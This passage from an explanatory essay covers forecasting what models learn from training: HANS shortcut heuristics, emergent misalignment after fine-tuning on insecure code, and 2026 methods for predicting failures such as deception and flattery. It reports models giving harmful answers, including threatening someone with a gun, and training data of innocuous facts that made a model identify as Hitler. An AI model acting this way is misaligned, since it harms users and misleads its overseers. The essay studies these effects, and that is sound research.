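The maze forecasters did well when they reasoned from what training had rewarded. Much the same reasoning produced one of the clearest successful forecasts about language models. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) named three shortcuts models might take when judging whether one sentence follows from another, and built a test that any model taking them would fail.

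### Three reading shortcuts named in advance

"The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this pair right by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that every word of the shorter sentence also appears in the longer one. If the longer sentence is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the words still match but the shorter sentence no longer follows.

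The table lists the three shortcuts, with how many MultiNLI training examples support and how many contradict each one. The counts in each row include those in the rows below it.

| The model assumes that a sentence implies | Example where this fails | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
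| Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| Any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

McCoy and colleagues based their forecast partly on these counts. When all the words match, answering "it follows" is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model could handle those with a separate shortcut and keep this one. They also considered architecture, and expected a model that ignores word order to be prone to the first shortcut, one that reads words in sequence to the second, and one that builds a tree of phrases to the third.

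McCoy and colleagues' test, HANS, has ten sentence templates for each shortcut, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer in five of them. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, choosing the vocabulary so that no sentence would be implausible enough to reveal the answer. They trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The last three columns show accuracy on the pairs where each shortcut fails.

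| Model | How it reads a sentence | MultiNLI | Matching words | Run of words | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | As words in no order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | In sequence | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | As a tree of phrases | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | All words at once, after pretraining | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Every model scored at least 93% where the shortcuts gave the right answer. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and did about equally well whichever answer was correct, so the shortcuts probably did not cause the workers' errors. Three linguists averaged 97%.

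McCoy and colleagues had therefore correctly predicted which shortcuts all four models would use, and their prediction would have failed if the models had passed the test. The prediction was not entirely new, because earlier researchers had found signs that models rely on matching words, and McCoy and Linzen had already run a pilot study on one type of pair. It also appeared in the same paper as the results.

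The counts predicted the results better than the architecture did. All the models failed on all three kinds of pair. SPINN, the tree-based model, did better on the phrase pairs than the other two models without pretraining, even though the forecast had singled it out as prone to that shortcut. Because nobody measured how easy the shortcuts were to learn, the forecast's success supports forecasting from how well a feature predicts the label more than it supports the idea that networks prefer easy features.

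BERT failed even though it could represent grammar. In other research, the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, yet it got 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training set, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every part of the test. In another run, they left out some templates, including passive sentences that imply their active version. BERT then got all of these passives wrong, perhaps because the passives that remained in training had taught it that a passive implies nothing.

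### Later scores on HANS

BERT still fails the test after ordinary training. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained it with ten seeds, and it averaged 52%, barely above the score for always answering "it follows". *UNMASK* (2026) also reports 52% overall, and about 10% on the pairs where matching words mislead.

Larger models do better when researchers ask them the question without training them on MultiNLI. Min and colleagues report 82% for GPT-4o and cite an earlier score of 75% for ChatGPT-3.5. If GPT-4o got every pair right where the shortcuts work, it got 64% right where they fail. Small models still score poorly, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for a version of Gemma 3 with a billion weights.

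Scores also depend on how the model is prompted. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama and Mistral models that had only been pretrained. The models did poorly when given no examples and much better with even one. Madaan and colleagues found almost no HANS sentences in the pretraining data they checked, so memorised answers probably don't explain the improvement. We can't tell from any of these scores whether a large model would keep its advantage after training on MultiNLI, the situation the 2019 forecast was about.

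### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned to answer programming requests with code containing security flaws also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, surprised many researchers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's team discovered it by accident.

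The dataset had 6,000 programming requests, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that models did not change in this way after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the requests presented as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and the context in which the model supplied it mattered.

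Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the effect appears, though it still depends on which topics the 48 questions covered.

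Schreiber and Goldstein's own test used 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. After training on secure code, one model completed it with the speaker ending the friendship. After training on insecure code, the same model described the speaker threatening the person with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models showed the effect with both seeds. Those two were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. Three others showed it with only one seed, and seven with neither.

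*Re-Emergent Misalignment* complicates the link with size, because it lists a model with 32 billion weights among those in which Betley and colleagues saw the strongest effects. The type of data also matters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance had a stronger effect than insecure code, and that subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. A forecaster who looked only for blatant harm in the training data could have ranked these datasets wrongly.

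Even harmless-looking data can change a model broadly. In an interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans discussed another experiment, in which his team added 90 biographical facts to the training data, such as a favourite soup and composer. All of them were true of Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify as him. Someone checking the facts one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them.

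The principle that networks prefer easy features would not have predicted what a model learns from training on insecure code. The training answers fit at least two rules: "write insecure code when asked for code" and "behave badly whatever the question". A forecaster could call the narrow rule easier because it leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged, or the broad rule easier because it has no condition about the topic. Either result would have fitted the principle afterwards, just as it would have fitted a network that recognised zebras by their coat or by their outline.

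### Is the broad lesson easier to learn?

Turner, Soligo and colleagues proposed an explanation along these lines in 2025. They compared the broad solution with a narrow one, in which the model behaves badly only on the subject of its training. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the broad solution was much easier to reach, as shown by measures of efficiency and stability.

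This lets researchers measure "easy", but too late to forecast the case being explained. The comparison requires a model that has learned each solution, and once researchers have trained the ordinary model, they can already tell from its answers whether it is broadly misaligned. They could instead make the comparison in one model and use the result to predict what would happen with another model or a new dataset. The 2026 forecasting methods described below use neither measure.

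The LessWrong post *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment*, which discusses the comparison, contains a related kind of prediction. Its author's simple model of the effect suggested that adding system prompts, or standing instructions, might weaken it, and they did. However, the author published the prediction together with the result and did not derive it from measurements of efficiency or stability.

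Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. They were looking for a narrower solution, in which the model fitted the advice equally well but behaved better on other subjects. They found no meaningful difference. This fits the claim that the broad solution is easier to reach, but changing the step size is a mild intervention that might not lead to a narrow solution even if one is nearby.

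The order of learning fits the claim less well. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models at intervals during training. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. If networks learned the easiest rule first, one might have expected the broad behaviour earlier. But Schreiber and Goldstein could have missed small early changes, since they looked for a statistically significant difference in a limited number of answers. Zhang and colleagues usually saw misalignment grow as training loss fell, which suggests a more gradual change.

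Another possibility is that pretraining had already made the broad behaviour easy to produce. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, identified a set of directions in a model's internal activity before training it on insecure code. Blocking these directions during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. However, blocking the identified directions also stopped the model from learning to write insecure code, so the experiment did not separate the broad behaviour from the narrow one.

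Li and colleagues doubt that one general direction explains the effect. They found that the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on medical advice was similar to the one in a model trained on financial advice, but nearly unrelated to the one in a model trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction even made the medical-advice model more misaligned. A measure of ease based on one dataset might therefore fail on another.

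### Predicting the results of fine-tuning

In 2026, several teams tried to predict the results of fine-tuning from information available beforehand. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ran the largest test. They combined 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception, and measured the failures with multiple-choice questions. For each combination, a forecaster had to estimate the probability that training would make the failure significantly more common and would increase it by more than harmless training does.

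The final test had 426 combinations, using the five strongest models and datasets that the forecasting system had not seen. The failure became more common in about 22% of them. Chen and colleagues scored forecasters partly by AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. AUROC is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher figure to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to one where it did not.

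Leading language models did little better than guessing when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for forecasts. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.653. On a test set balanced between the two outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448, so there was no sign that they were especially good at predicting how training would change them.

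Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster that combines four signals in a small statistical model. Two are ratings from an AI system that reads the dataset and judges how strongly it pushes towards the failure in question and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour. The other two are how often the failure appeared in other training runs and how often the model already showed it. The forecaster scored 0.801 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test.

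That is well above chance but would still produce many false alarms. If the forecaster is equally accurate on both kinds of case and failures increase in 22% of cases, only about 39% of its warnings will be right. The forecaster scored 0.134 on the squared-gap measure used above for the maze forecasts, while always forecasting 22% would have scored about 0.17.

The result favours the view that training data determines what a model learns. The dataset explained more of the variation than the model or the failure did, and the forecaster relied almost entirely on how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour. None of the four signals directly measures how easy a behaviour is to learn. But many of the datasets were written to produce a particular failure, which probably made their content more informative than ordinary data. The test also covered only training on 1,000 examples and used multiple-choice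 answers, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) predicted the preferences a model would learn from training data without having anyone judge the data. They ran the training examples through the model before training it on them, averaged its internal activity, and added a multiple of that average to its activity while it answered test questions. The examples were meant to make the model favour certain things, but did not appear to be about those things. The table shows how often one model named each of them as its favourite.

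| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method correctly predicted the direction of change in three of the four cases, but it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. The preference for New York also fell to 0.8% after training on ordinary data, so something other than the intended bias probably caused the drop.

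These forecasts were not fully fair, because Wang and colleagues tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result. The choice of multiple can reverse a forecast. In one version of the Reagan test, which used only four training examples, doubling the average gave a forecast of 17.6% and tripling it gave zero.

Li and colleagues asked the narrower question of which prompts would bring out the misalignment after training. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the trained model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Similarly, the maze network became less likely to reach the cheese the farther the cheese was from where it had been in training.

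The correlation would probably be weaker than −0.73 if the method were used to predict the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer of each model that gave the best correlation. They also used only prompts that could plausibly have a harmful answer. Still, many other layers showed the same pattern, and the original models showed almost none of it before training.

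A forecast based only on what the examples mean can also miss the effects of apparently minor features, such as format and length. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, and the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but that this was largely due to a difference in answer length.

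### A measure of ease taken before fine-tuning

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, came closer to testing whether ease of learning predicts what a language model will do. They took facts that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is on, and replaced each continent with an arbitrary animal. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on some of the places without mentioning continents, then tested it on others. A model trained to answer "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich if it uses what it had already learned about continents.

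Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how accurately a linear decoder could read facts, such as a subject's continent, from a model's internal activity. They tested 70 kinds of fact in 11 models. Within each model, the decoder's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new cases, and it was a better predictor than the original model's ability to state the facts. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for that ability, the amount of training data, the number of possible answers and how common the subjects were in pretraining text.

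They had fixed the decoder's main settings in advance and kept the test cases out of the measurement, so this is a much cleaner forecast than one whose measure was adjusted afterwards. But the decoder and the fine-tuned model learn nearly the same task. One groups the training places by continent and the other by animal, and the groups are the same. A strong correlation is therefore less surprising than one between two unrelated measurements.

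The experiment also had no competing shortcut, so it predicted only how well a model would extend one rule. To test which of two rules a model would choose, researchers could first measure whether nationality or language is easier to read from the original model. They could then train it on French people who write in French and English people who write in English, giving each group its own animal, and ask which animal goes with an English person who writes in French.
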